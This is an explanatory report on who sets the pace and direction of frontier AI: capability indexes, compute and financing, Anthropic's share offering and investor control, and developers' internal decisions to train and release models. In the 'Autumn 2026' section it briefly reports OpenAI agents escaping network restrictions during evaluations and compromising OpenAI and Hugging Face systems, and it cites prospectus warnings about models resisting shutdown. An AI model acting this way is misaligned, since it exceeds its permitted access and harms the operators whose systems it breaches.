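# Who decides how fast AI advances, and who is responsible for its pace and direction

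## What pace, direction and responsibility mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems able to do things people do by thinking, such as writing, translating, programming or proving theorems. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make the most capable systems, which have improved quickly through the 2020s. How quickly they improve, and at what, depends on many people's decisions. Companies choose what to train and when to release it, investors choose what to fund, governments choose what to permit or subsidise, and customers and voters welcome some of the results and resist others. Each of these groups has at some point said that another group makes the real decision. Working out who sets the pace and direction of AI, and who is responsible for them, takes some engineering, economics, law and moral philosophy, and the key words mean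 different things in those fields.

### Frontier AI and its stages

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the term covers different models each year. A developer is a company or laboratory that trains these models. Compute is the processing power used to train and run them, which in practice means large numbers of specialised chips in data centres.

Developing a frontier model takes months. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer feeds large amounts of text, code and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network until it predicts well what comes next. The developer spends most of the money at this stage, before anyone knows how good the model will be. Post-training makes the model useful, partly with examples of good answers and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and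 the training strengthens whatever led to success. In evaluation, staff and sometimes outsiders test what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Internal use, in which the developer's own employees work with the model, often to build the next one, may begin before the evaluations end. Release comes last and may happen in steps, from a few chosen customers to the general public. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, cannot take them back.

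The public usually hears only about the release of an AI model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, describes the release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. It calls for a record of the earlier decisions that made the release inevitable, such as which evaluations staff ran and which incidents they classed as minor.

### Measuring pace

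Pace means how fast the capabilities of the best AI models rise. No single test can track it for long, because once the best models score near 100 per cent a better model has nowhere to go. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in the field, gets round this by pooling many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each test it fits a logistic curve, which in its standard form is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

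where c is the model's general capability, d is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply scores climb around that difficulty. Since many models have results on the same tests, the fit can place all of them on one scale. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, of August 2025, at 150, and a single value has no meaning by itself. Differences do have one: a ten-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, and a steeper slope means faster progress.

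On Epoch AI's index, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before they answer. Fourteen points is seven-tenths of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year. When Epoch AI split the record at April 2024, it found gains of about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after it. OpenAI measures a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

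Single models are much harder to place on the index. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5, the leader in June 2026, ran from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to nearly half a year of progress at the current rate. The index is therefore a fair guide to the trend over a year or two, but a poor guide to which company pulled ahead last month. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that Epoch switched on 4 November 2026 to a Bayesian model with better-justified uncertainty estimates. The 14-point figure predates that change.

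The other common measure is human working time. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gave the same tasks to AI agents, meaning models with tools that act over many steps. They then fitted a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. It measures task difficulty rather than how long an agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent with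 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year. More recent estimates show faster growth. METR published an update on 20 November 2026, from which Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or a tenfold rise each year. The best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal's figures come through The Information, a business news outlet. The two measures roughly agree. When the Epoch index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the METR horizon, so 14 points a year would imply a doubling about every four months.

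From May 2026, METR's tracker carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, because few of those tasks were long enough. METR (2026) counted only 31 tasks in its suite of 228 that took people eight hours or longer, so a model that passes nearly all of those leaves little data for fitting a curve. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer tasks and tasks that call for judgement. Models did badly on the judgement tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, which may explain much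 of why models did worse on the judgement tasks.

Smaller doubts apply to the numbers across the whole scale. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting errors in the human timings might cut frontier horizons by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out any cut from nothing to 60 per cent. METR (2026) describes a follow-up in which horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data and found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold, so a constant doubling time need not mean constant progress.

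Whether either yardstick captures useful work is also disputed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, including the two at the top of its index. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far less than a working week. The figure in March was 23 per cent. Naam, a critic of AI forecasts, concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts mislead about both present ability and its growth. He seems to be right about present ability, at least for tasks that nobody has tidied up beforehand. OpenAI's data are weaker evidence about growth than he allows, since the company cautions that its staff may hand over different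 tasks as the models improve, which alone could flatten or steepen the curve.

Pace can also mean how fast a single developer is advancing. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate includes unreleased models, so public indexes may not reflect it yet. Outsiders can check little of the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

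### Direction

Direction means which capabilities, uses and safeguards the effort goes into. OpenAI changed its direction between January and September 2026, when its researchers' documented working weeks on safety and alignment (making models do what people intend) rose by 77 per cent through new hires and transfers from other teams. The Epoch index would not show this change, because it combines scores on tests of skill, and a model can score well with strong safeguards or with hardly any. People who object to AI's current course because it is too fast may therefore want quite different remedies from people who object because it serves the wrong ends.

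### Senses of responsibility

"Responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "pace". Philosophers of law, most notably H. L. A. Hart, have long distinguished several senses of the word, and four of them matter here.

Causal responsibility means having helped to bring something about. It implies no fault, so even a storm can be causally responsible for damage. Responsibility by role is a duty that comes with a position, such as a captain's duty for a ship, and it exists before anything goes wrong. Legal liability means that the law can make someone pay or suffer a penalty. A company can be liable when none of its employees are, and some rules make people liable even if they took every reasonable care. In most of this debate, moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise.

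A person is usually to blame for an outcome only if they contributed to it, knew or should have known what was likely to follow, and had control, meaning a real chance to do otherwise. All three come in degrees. The conditions of knowledge and control go back to Aristotle, who excused people for what they did in ignorance or under compulsion, though not for ignorance that was their own fault.

Control is the most troublesome condition in large organisations. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control exists if someone could monitor or stop an AI system. Institutional control exists only if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. A company can have the first without the second, for example if it has a working off switch but nobody in a position to use it.

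Responsibility can also concern the past or the future. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable or to blame for what has happened. Forward-looking responsibility means having a duty to bring about or prevent something, and it does not depend on past fault. A fire brigade, for example, has a duty to fight fires it did not start.

### An invented release

Suppose a fund finances a developer called Harrow on condition that it launches a new model by the end of June. Harrow finishes pretraining in March. In post-training, the head of research spends most of the compute on programming and computer security, which customers pay for, and the safeguards team gets what remains. In May an outside evaluator finds that a patient user can get the model to write working attacks on the software that runs water plants. The evaluator tells the chief executive, who has the authority to delay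 the launch. She releases the model on 28 June because a rival is about to launch. In August a criminal uses it to cut off a town's water for two days by exploiting a flaw that the water company knew about and had not fixed.

If Harrow's model scores three points above the previous best on the Epoch index, it has advanced the frontier about as far as the recent trend would in two and a half months, which is its contribution to pace. How Harrow divides compute between security skills and safeguards shows its direction.

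The fund, the head of research, the engineers who ran the pretraining, the chief executive, the criminal and the water company all have causal responsibility. By role, the chief executive was responsible for deciding on the release and the water company for making the repair. Legal responsibility depends on the country. A court might convict the criminal and order Harrow to pay damages without holding any individual at the company liable, or it might find that no rule applies to Harrow.

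Blame depends on what each party did, knew and could have done differently. The criminal intended the harm, but the chief executive can still be blamed, because she contributed to it, had read the evaluator's finding and could have waited. The evaluator knew as much as she did but did not contribute to the harm and had no power to stop the release. The pretraining engineers contributed, but in March there was no finding for them to know about. The fund is harder to judge. It contributed and could have waived its deadline, but nobody had told it about the water plants, so its share of the blame depends on whether an investor that sets a launch date should ask what the tests have found.

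Forward-looking duties apply even before any of this is settled. Harrow must now repair the model or withdraw it, and the water company must fix the flaw. The national legislature may have a duty to write rules on such releases even if nobody could have expected it to foresee this one.

### Three questions to keep apart

The fund's deadline and the rival's calendar largely determined how fast Harrow launched, because its chief executive accepted both. She is responsible for that speed before anyone else. Possibly someone other than a chief executive ought to decide whether a model with such a finding is released, though people will disagree about expertise, legitimacy and how much say the people who drink the water should have.

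These questions call for different kinds of evidence. Who sets the speed is a question of cause and effect. Who must answer for it depends on rules, roles and the conditions for blame. Who ought to decide is a question of authority, which no measurement of pace could settle. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to another. Competitive pressure does not prove that a chief executive is blameless, since she could have waited. Even if she is to blame, a government department might not have chosen better.

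Controlling one company's speed does not control the frontier's. Rosenbacke and colleagues write, "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others." In their account, the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop belong to different groups. Companies build and decide, independent evaluators can look and warn, and governments can regulate only inside their own borders.

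### Autumn 2026

Events in 2026 made these distinctions urgent. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone directing the individual steps. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow its capability gains, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. By then the heads of the largest laboratories were saying publicly that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. President Trump replied "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*, while former president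 Barack Obama wanted the public involved in the decisions. In November METR attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research and ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause, but stressed that the 80 per cent figure was highly uncertain. METR also reported no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

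## Who supplies the money, chips and power that set the speed

METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the reason Anthropic sped up, but compute still matters a great deal to the speed of progress. A developer whose compute grows several times over each year will keep improving its models even if its progress never accelerates, and most of the money, chips and electricity behind that growth come from people outside the company.

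### How the inputs multiply

A developer can train its models with more compute, or it can get more from each unit of compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the usual name for the return on each unit, and it rises when researchers find better network designs, training methods or data. Epoch AI estimates that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In 2024 it estimated that the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so efficiency grows a little under threefold a year. Because a developer applies the better methods to its whole, larger stock of compute, the two gains multiply:

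growth in effective compute = 5 × 3 = 15 times a year

Effective compute here means the amount a developer would need, using last year's methods, to get the same result.

Suppose compute growth halved, so that developers took two years to achieve the increase they now achieve in one. Compute would then grow about 2.2 times a year instead of five. Efficiency would still triple each year, so effective compute would grow about 6.7 times a year, and a hundredfold rise would take 29 months instead of 20. Progress would therefore slow by about 30 per cent, less than the 50 per cent cut in compute growth. With no compute growth at all, the same rise would take about 50 months. If points on the Epoch index follow the logarithm of effective compute, which is a rough but common assumption, halving compute growth would cut the yearly gain from 14 points to about 10.

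These inputs are uncertain, efficiency more so than compute. Epoch AI's 95 per cent interval for the halving time ran from five months to fourteen, or efficiency gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. If the gain is 5.3 times, halving compute growth would slow progress by a quarter, and if it is 1.8 times, by more than a third. Estimates that also count gains from post-training are higher than threefold. Falling prices also suggest faster gains, though less reliably. The research firm Morningstar found that the price of processing the same text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. That is roughly a sevenfold fall each year, but cheaper chips and fiercer competition also lower prices. Individual models can depart from the trend in compute. Epoch AI judged that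 OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning gave a better return at the time.

The worked example also treats compute and efficiency as independent, but they are linked because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only a minority of it on the final training runs of the models it released. If slower compute growth also halved the rate of efficiency gains, effective compute would grow 3.9 times a year and progress would be half as fast. But researchers who are short of compute may look harder for savings, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did when it trained on the restricted chips it could buy. How much slower compute growth would affect efficiency gains depends on how well skilled researchers,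 and lately AI agents, can make up for missing experiments, and economists disagree about that.

How developers divide research compute also affects AI's direction. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that in a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic gave safety 6 per cent of its AI research compute and 12 per cent of the compute used for AI-driven research. Anthropic told investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

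### Chips and electricity

Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia and AMD, on Google's tensor processing units, which Broadcom helps design, and on Amazon's Trainium. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, it wrote software that spreads work across all of them, partly to depend less on any single supplier. This makes it harder for any one chip designer to slow the company down, but Anthropic still depends on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the main versions of all these chips. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic named this dependence as a significant vulnerability, citing earthquakes and other disasters, tension with China, power failures and trade restrictions.

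Electricity takes longer to arrange than chips. Epoch AI has estimated that the power drawn by the largest training runs more than doubles each year, which is slower than the growth in compute because chips become more efficient and runs last longer. Anthropic warned investors of delayed grid connections, which it attributed to permits, lawsuits and supply shortages, and towns in several countries have refused data centres. Capacity often arrives years after the contract is signed. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter from the advisory firm capefearadvisors, describes a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, which the owner, TeraWulf, is to deliver across 2027 and 2028.

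| Input | Who controls it | How soon a decision would change the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute for a training run | The developer's leadership | Weeks to months, when the model from that run comes out late |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Researchers at developers and universities | Months, and hard to hold back because methods spread |
| Experiments and research labour | Heads of research, staff who can leave, and increasingly AI agents | Weeks, once managers move people or compute |
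| Chips | Designers such as Nvidia, Google and Broadcom; TSMC; governments that license exports | One to two years, since installed chips keep running |
| Electricity and data centres | Builders, utilities, grid operators, permit authorities | Two to five years |
| Money | Technology companies, shareholders, lenders | From 90 days, where a contract allows exit, to several years |

These times are rough orders of magnitude, inferred from contract terms and building schedules. They suggest that people outside the AI developers have the most influence over how fast models that do not yet exist are developed. Anthropic has reserved capacity worth $125 billion to $150 billion that is expected to become available between 2028 and 2031. Whoever finances or refuses that capacity now is helping to set the pace at the end of the decade, without knowing what the models of that time will be able to do.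 The developers have more influence over next summer's models, so someone worried about those would have to persuade them.

### Where the money comes from

The largest sums come from technology companies that pay for data centres mainly from their own profits. After the first quarter of 2026, the Financial Times counted about $725 billion in planned capital spending for the year at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 77 per cent more than in 2025. Amazon later raised its own plan to about $220 billion. AI accounts for most of the increase, though some of the money buys warehouses and ordinary cloud servers. A company that builds from profits does not need to persuade banks or new shareholders to fund it each year, so outsiders have few chances to ask about the pace. That may be changing, as Google and Meta were both seeking new capital by the autumn.

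Developers without such profits rent computing capacity. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* totals the deals Anthropic had signed since October 2025 and describes a company scrambling to meet unexpected demand for its programming tools. The $517 billion is an upper estimate, though The Information says some deals may have stayed private. The deals cover 14.8 gigawatts of capacity, and Google and Amazon are to supply about 11 of those, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд*. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

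Anthropic's own draft prospectus, which Reuters saw in September, gave almost the same total. According to the Reuters account in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners: $161.2 billion on equipment leases related to Broadcom, $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon, $31.4 billion with Microsoft, up to $84.5 billion with Elon Musk's xAI, and over $20 billion with AMD. Anthropic must pay about 80 per cent of the total whether or not it uses the capacity, and the Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts add up to about the same share. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay the difference.

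Other totals range from $417 billion to $900.9 billion. The lowest, from TechCentral.ie, covers firm commitments to rent chips and servers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by thezvi, a blogger who follows AI, puts the total at roughly $800 billion. The highest comes from a headline in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) and refers to the prospectus as it stood in November. The totals differ partly because Anthropic signed contracts in the meantime and partly because some include capacity that it can still give up.

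The difference matters for pace because a developer can leave some contracts and not others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic's arrangement with Musk's companies had grown by October to as much as $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips are running. That is about $9 billion a quarter, more than the $5.6 billion Anthropic spent on all its compute in the second quarter of 2026. But from early 2027 Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, so if it wanted to slow down, it could drop its most expensive monthly bill in about three months.

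Suppliers want commitments of this kind because they borrow against them. In one arrangement that capefearadvisors traced through four companies' filings, a separate vehicle bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle owes about $35 billion. Its lenders rely on Anthropic's rent for repayment, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt. Many suppliers also own part of their customer. Google and Amazon hold Anthropic shares, and AMD committed to buy up to $5 billion of them while supplying the company with chips. The International Monetary Fund fears that a disappointment in AI profits would hit share prices, debts and promised revenue together, because the same few companies have stakes in all of them.

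### Do the contracts force the pace?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this money is a bet on speed and prevents the companies from slowing down. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year without further growth. Spread evenly over ten years, the $417 billion of firm commitments would cost about $42 billion a year, which Anthropic could just about pay from that revenue. The $800 billion total would cost $80 billion a year, which it could not. In June it also held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. A pause of some weeks or months would therefore not put anyone's repayment in doubt, but a standstill of several years would if Anthropic kept all its contracts.

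The reported terms don't oblige Anthropic to train anything, and it could use every rented chip to answer customers' questions or to study safety. But it needs revenue to pay its fixed bills, and more than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. In the draft prospectus, the company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to stay competitive. Rosenbacke and colleagues are therefore largely right about the direction of the pressure, but they overstate its strength, at least for delays as short as those any developer has announced so far.

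Suppliers have mixed interests. Google earns money when Anthropic grows but also sells a rival model, so it might gain or lose from a slower Anthropic. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) quotes a venture investor, Veni Dhir, who expects the infrastructure companies to earn the most certain returns. They are paid for capacity, so they would need a very strong case to see a pause as good business. They could also slow Anthropic for reasons unrelated to safety, by raising prices or favouring their own models. Anthropic warned that its interests and theirs may not be "fully aligned", and almost half its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the clouds of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft.

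### What Anthropic told investors about delay

Anthropic filed its registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, at an offer price of $83 a share. Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe their risks, and Anthropic's filing did so in 93 of its 335 pages. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with 38 pages at SpaceX, which listed in June. Page counts are a poor measure of danger because companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News, and their lawyers write these lists to guard against shareholder lawsuits.

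Anthropic disclosed in the filing that it had held back pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened protection against theft of the model's weights. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The company added that its precautions might let less careful rivals improve their models faster than Anthropic could.

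Rapid progress can also hurt investors. Anthropic wrote that its models might develop faster than it could put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI's role in its own research might push progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It also warned that a serious accident at another developer could lead to public anger and regulation across the whole industry. Investors who take that warning seriously have a financial reason to want every developer to be careful, including developers whose shares they don't own. Few investors can act on that reason, but the largest funds own shares in nearly all the big technology companies and would lose money on all of them at once.

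thezvi draws a harsher conclusion from the text. In his reading, Anthropic will not pace the frontier unless the industry does so together, plans to build its business on recursive self-improvement, and expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He also thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, so as to sound like a normal business. David Hsu of the Wharton School, in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said that the company "is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while it acknowledges that capability could outpace safety. Either way, anyone who bought shares in November had the chance to know what the money was for.

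### What investors can do

A shareholder can vote, seek a place on the board, attach conditions to new money, go to court or sell. Anthropic built its share structure so that ordinary shareholders have little voting power. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public buys Class A shares, with one vote each. A single Class F share, which belongs to a company the seven co-founders control, always has 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the board through a separate class. Strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which have no vote unless the law requires one. Even if every public shareholder voted for Anthropic to move slower or faster, the founders could outvote them, and the public shareholders could not elect a majority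 of the board.

Other developers are not much more open to outside influence. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's company. Outside shareholders could in principle decide a vote at Microsoft or Amazon, but shareholder proposals on AI have so far asked mostly for disclosure. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, asked Apple for a report on its use of AI. Over a third of the votes supported the proposal, a high share for one that management opposed, but it did not concern the speed of AI development.

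Conditions on new money have had more effect, and they have mostly favoured scale. In October 2025, AMD agreed that OpenAI could earn up to 160 million AMD shares in stages as it installed up to six gigawatts of AMD chips, so OpenAI would earn them sooner if it built faster. In March 2025, the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but kept the right to cut the sum to $20 billion if the company did not change its legal structure by the end of the year. A funder could similarly make its money depend on an outside safety test. As far as is publicly known, no large investor in a frontier developer has made its money depend on slower development.

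Investors can also get their way without board votes. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board reinstated him within five days. Microsoft did not present this as a dispute about pace, but its offer made it very hard for the board to keep to its decision.

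Some investors have wanted a slower pace. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No laboratory did so, including Anthropic. An early shareholder can put careful people in charge of a company, which may do some good, but cannot make its rivals slow down.

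American law also gives Anthropic's investors a way to challenge its directors in court. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose in its charter, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. The prospectus says this may reduce the value of the shares. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders in a listed company can sue if directors neglect this balance, provided they hold shares worth at least $2 million, which meant about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price. The people affected cannot sue on this ground unless they are also shareholders. Courts defer to informed directors with no personal interest in a decision, so a suit would probably fail against a board that had discussed a risky launch and approved it. It would probably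 also fail against a board that had chosen to wait, which gives a cautious chief executive more protection than people who blame shareholder pressure for the pace of AI tend to admit.

### How markets took the calls to slow down

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares when Amodei published his essay calling for pacing on 12 September, so there was no share price from which to judge investors' reaction directly. The valuation that bankers and shareholders discussed for Anthropic fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to around $1.5 trillion by the time of the public filing. TechCentral.ie attributes the fall to slower quarterly sales growth, which dropped from 145 per cent to 45 per cent. A target above $2 trillion was still circulating after the essay appeared, which also suggests that the essay did not lower the valuation much.

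The November call came after the listing and gives slightly better evidence. The shares had opened 34 per cent above the offer price on 19 November and fallen below it the following week. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which included draft rules for the industry and two steps that Anthropic would take at once. It would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, and wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve its successors. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8 per cent that morning, to $98.85.

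The rise in Anthropic's shares is not good evidence that investors favored slowing down. MSCI, which compiles indexes that many funds copy, was adding Anthropic at the close of trading that day, so index funds had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. Tech Trenches, a blog that is very critical of the company, points this out and adds that the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so investors had known of it for five weeks. The blog treats this as the delay described in the essay, which seems likely from the dates. Investors may also have bid up the shares because they expected Amodei's proposed law to protect Anthropic. He wanted Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every company at or near the frontier, and a company that has just sold $81 billion of shares can bear that more easily than a smaller rival can.

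The November price suggests only that investors did not treat a six-week delay as a serious loss. Anthropic had warned that pauses could cost revenue, but there was no rush to sell when it announced one. This is one piece of evidence against the claim by some chief executives that the market would punish them for a short pause. However, Anthropic's products went on selling during the delay, and investors might have reacted differently to a hold on a model that customers were waiting for.

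### The case that funders share responsibility

An AI developer cannot train a frontier model without billions of dollars of other people's money or chips, so funders meet the condition of having contributed. Those who bought Anthropic's shares in the offering also largely meet the condition of knowledge, because the prospectus contained 93 pages of warnings, including catastrophic harm, models that resist shutdown, and safety work that falls behind. The fund in the invented Harrow case, by contrast, could say that nobody had told it about the water plants. Funders also had some control, because they could have refused or asked for terms.

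Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask an investment fund the same questions they ask a laboratory, beginning with who can say no and who is accountable for saying yes. Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which governments endorsed in 2011, businesses should already try to prevent or reduce harms directly linked to their business relationships, even if they did not contribute to those harms. The UN human rights office has said that the principles apply to institutional investors with minority holdings. The principles are not law, and a fund that ignores them faces little more than criticism.

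Investors reply that their job is to price risk, not to direct research. They argue that buyers read the warnings and pay less for a riskier company, so recklessness costs the company money. In their view, a fund manager is not competent to judge whether a training run is safe and would do harm by pretending otherwise. She also owes a duty to the savers whose money she manages, and if she refuses to buy, somebody else will, at nearly the same price.

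The pricing argument works only for losses that fall on the company. Suppose a release carries a one per cent chance of $100 billion of damage to other people, and the courts would make the developer pay $10 billion of it. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a well-informed market will take only $100 million off the value of the shares. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so they have still less reason to care about the largest disasters. As thezvi remarks, an AI that killed everyone would leave the company's shares and bonds worth the same as each other, so that risk cannot affect which of them a buyer prefers. Market prices therefore give developers the least incentive to avoid the worst harms. Stronger liability would change this by making the company pay for outsiders' losses, but legislatures and courts decide how far liability extends.

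Most funders do not direct AI research, but a few do. A pension saver whose index fund bought Anthropic on 30 November made no decision about AI. The fund followed MSCI's index, whose rules cover size and tradability but not safety. It would be odd to blame the saver, though the fund's managers still choose how to vote and whether to press the companies they own. Google, Amazon and Broadcom, by contrast, decide how many chips a developer gets, negotiate terms with it directly, and employ people who can understand an evaluator's report. They would also be hard to replace at short notice. If funders have a duty to ask what the tests have found before they finance the next training run, it falls first on these suppliers, and on the buyers in large private rounds. Those buyers can still set conditions, whereas by the time shares reach a public exchange, the company already has most of the money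 and the founders control the vote.

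## How an AI developer decides to train, release or hold back a model

Suppliers and investors can refuse a developer chips or money, but a few people inside the company decide how to use what it gets. They make at least four decisions about each model: whether to start pretraining, whether to train it further, whether to let the company's staff and AI agents use it, and whether to release it. Each of the largest developers also has a safety framework, its own published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. Much depends on who has stop authority, the recognised power of a named person or body to prevent or halt a training run, internal use or a release.

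### Four decisions

The chief executive and the heads of research decide the size and date of a pretraining run, which takes up much of the company's compute for months. They have to decide before there is a model to test. Researchers can train small versions and extrapolate, which gives them a fair idea of how well the large one will predict text, and they have the previous model's test results. But they can't learn from either whether the new model will be able to help somebody make a pathogen.

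Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, requires the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, to agree on whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and which development and release plans may go ahead. They work from a Risk Report, which Anthropic's specialists write and colleagues criticise. But Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not before each training run, and they cover models already in use, so it can start pretraining a model that no report has assessed.

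OpenAI's early safeguards covered the release of models but not the decision to train them. OpenAI (2023) described a joint board with Microsoft that had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level.

Further training gives staff something to test, but it has also become dangerous in itself, because a model in reinforcement learning now acts through software tools and can do damage before it is finished. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were not yet products. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman conceded in September that the older frameworks had dealt mainly with the release of finished models. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose, before any reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a frontier model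 much more capable. Under its framework, OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, so staff who find the safety case weak can advise against the run but not forbid it.

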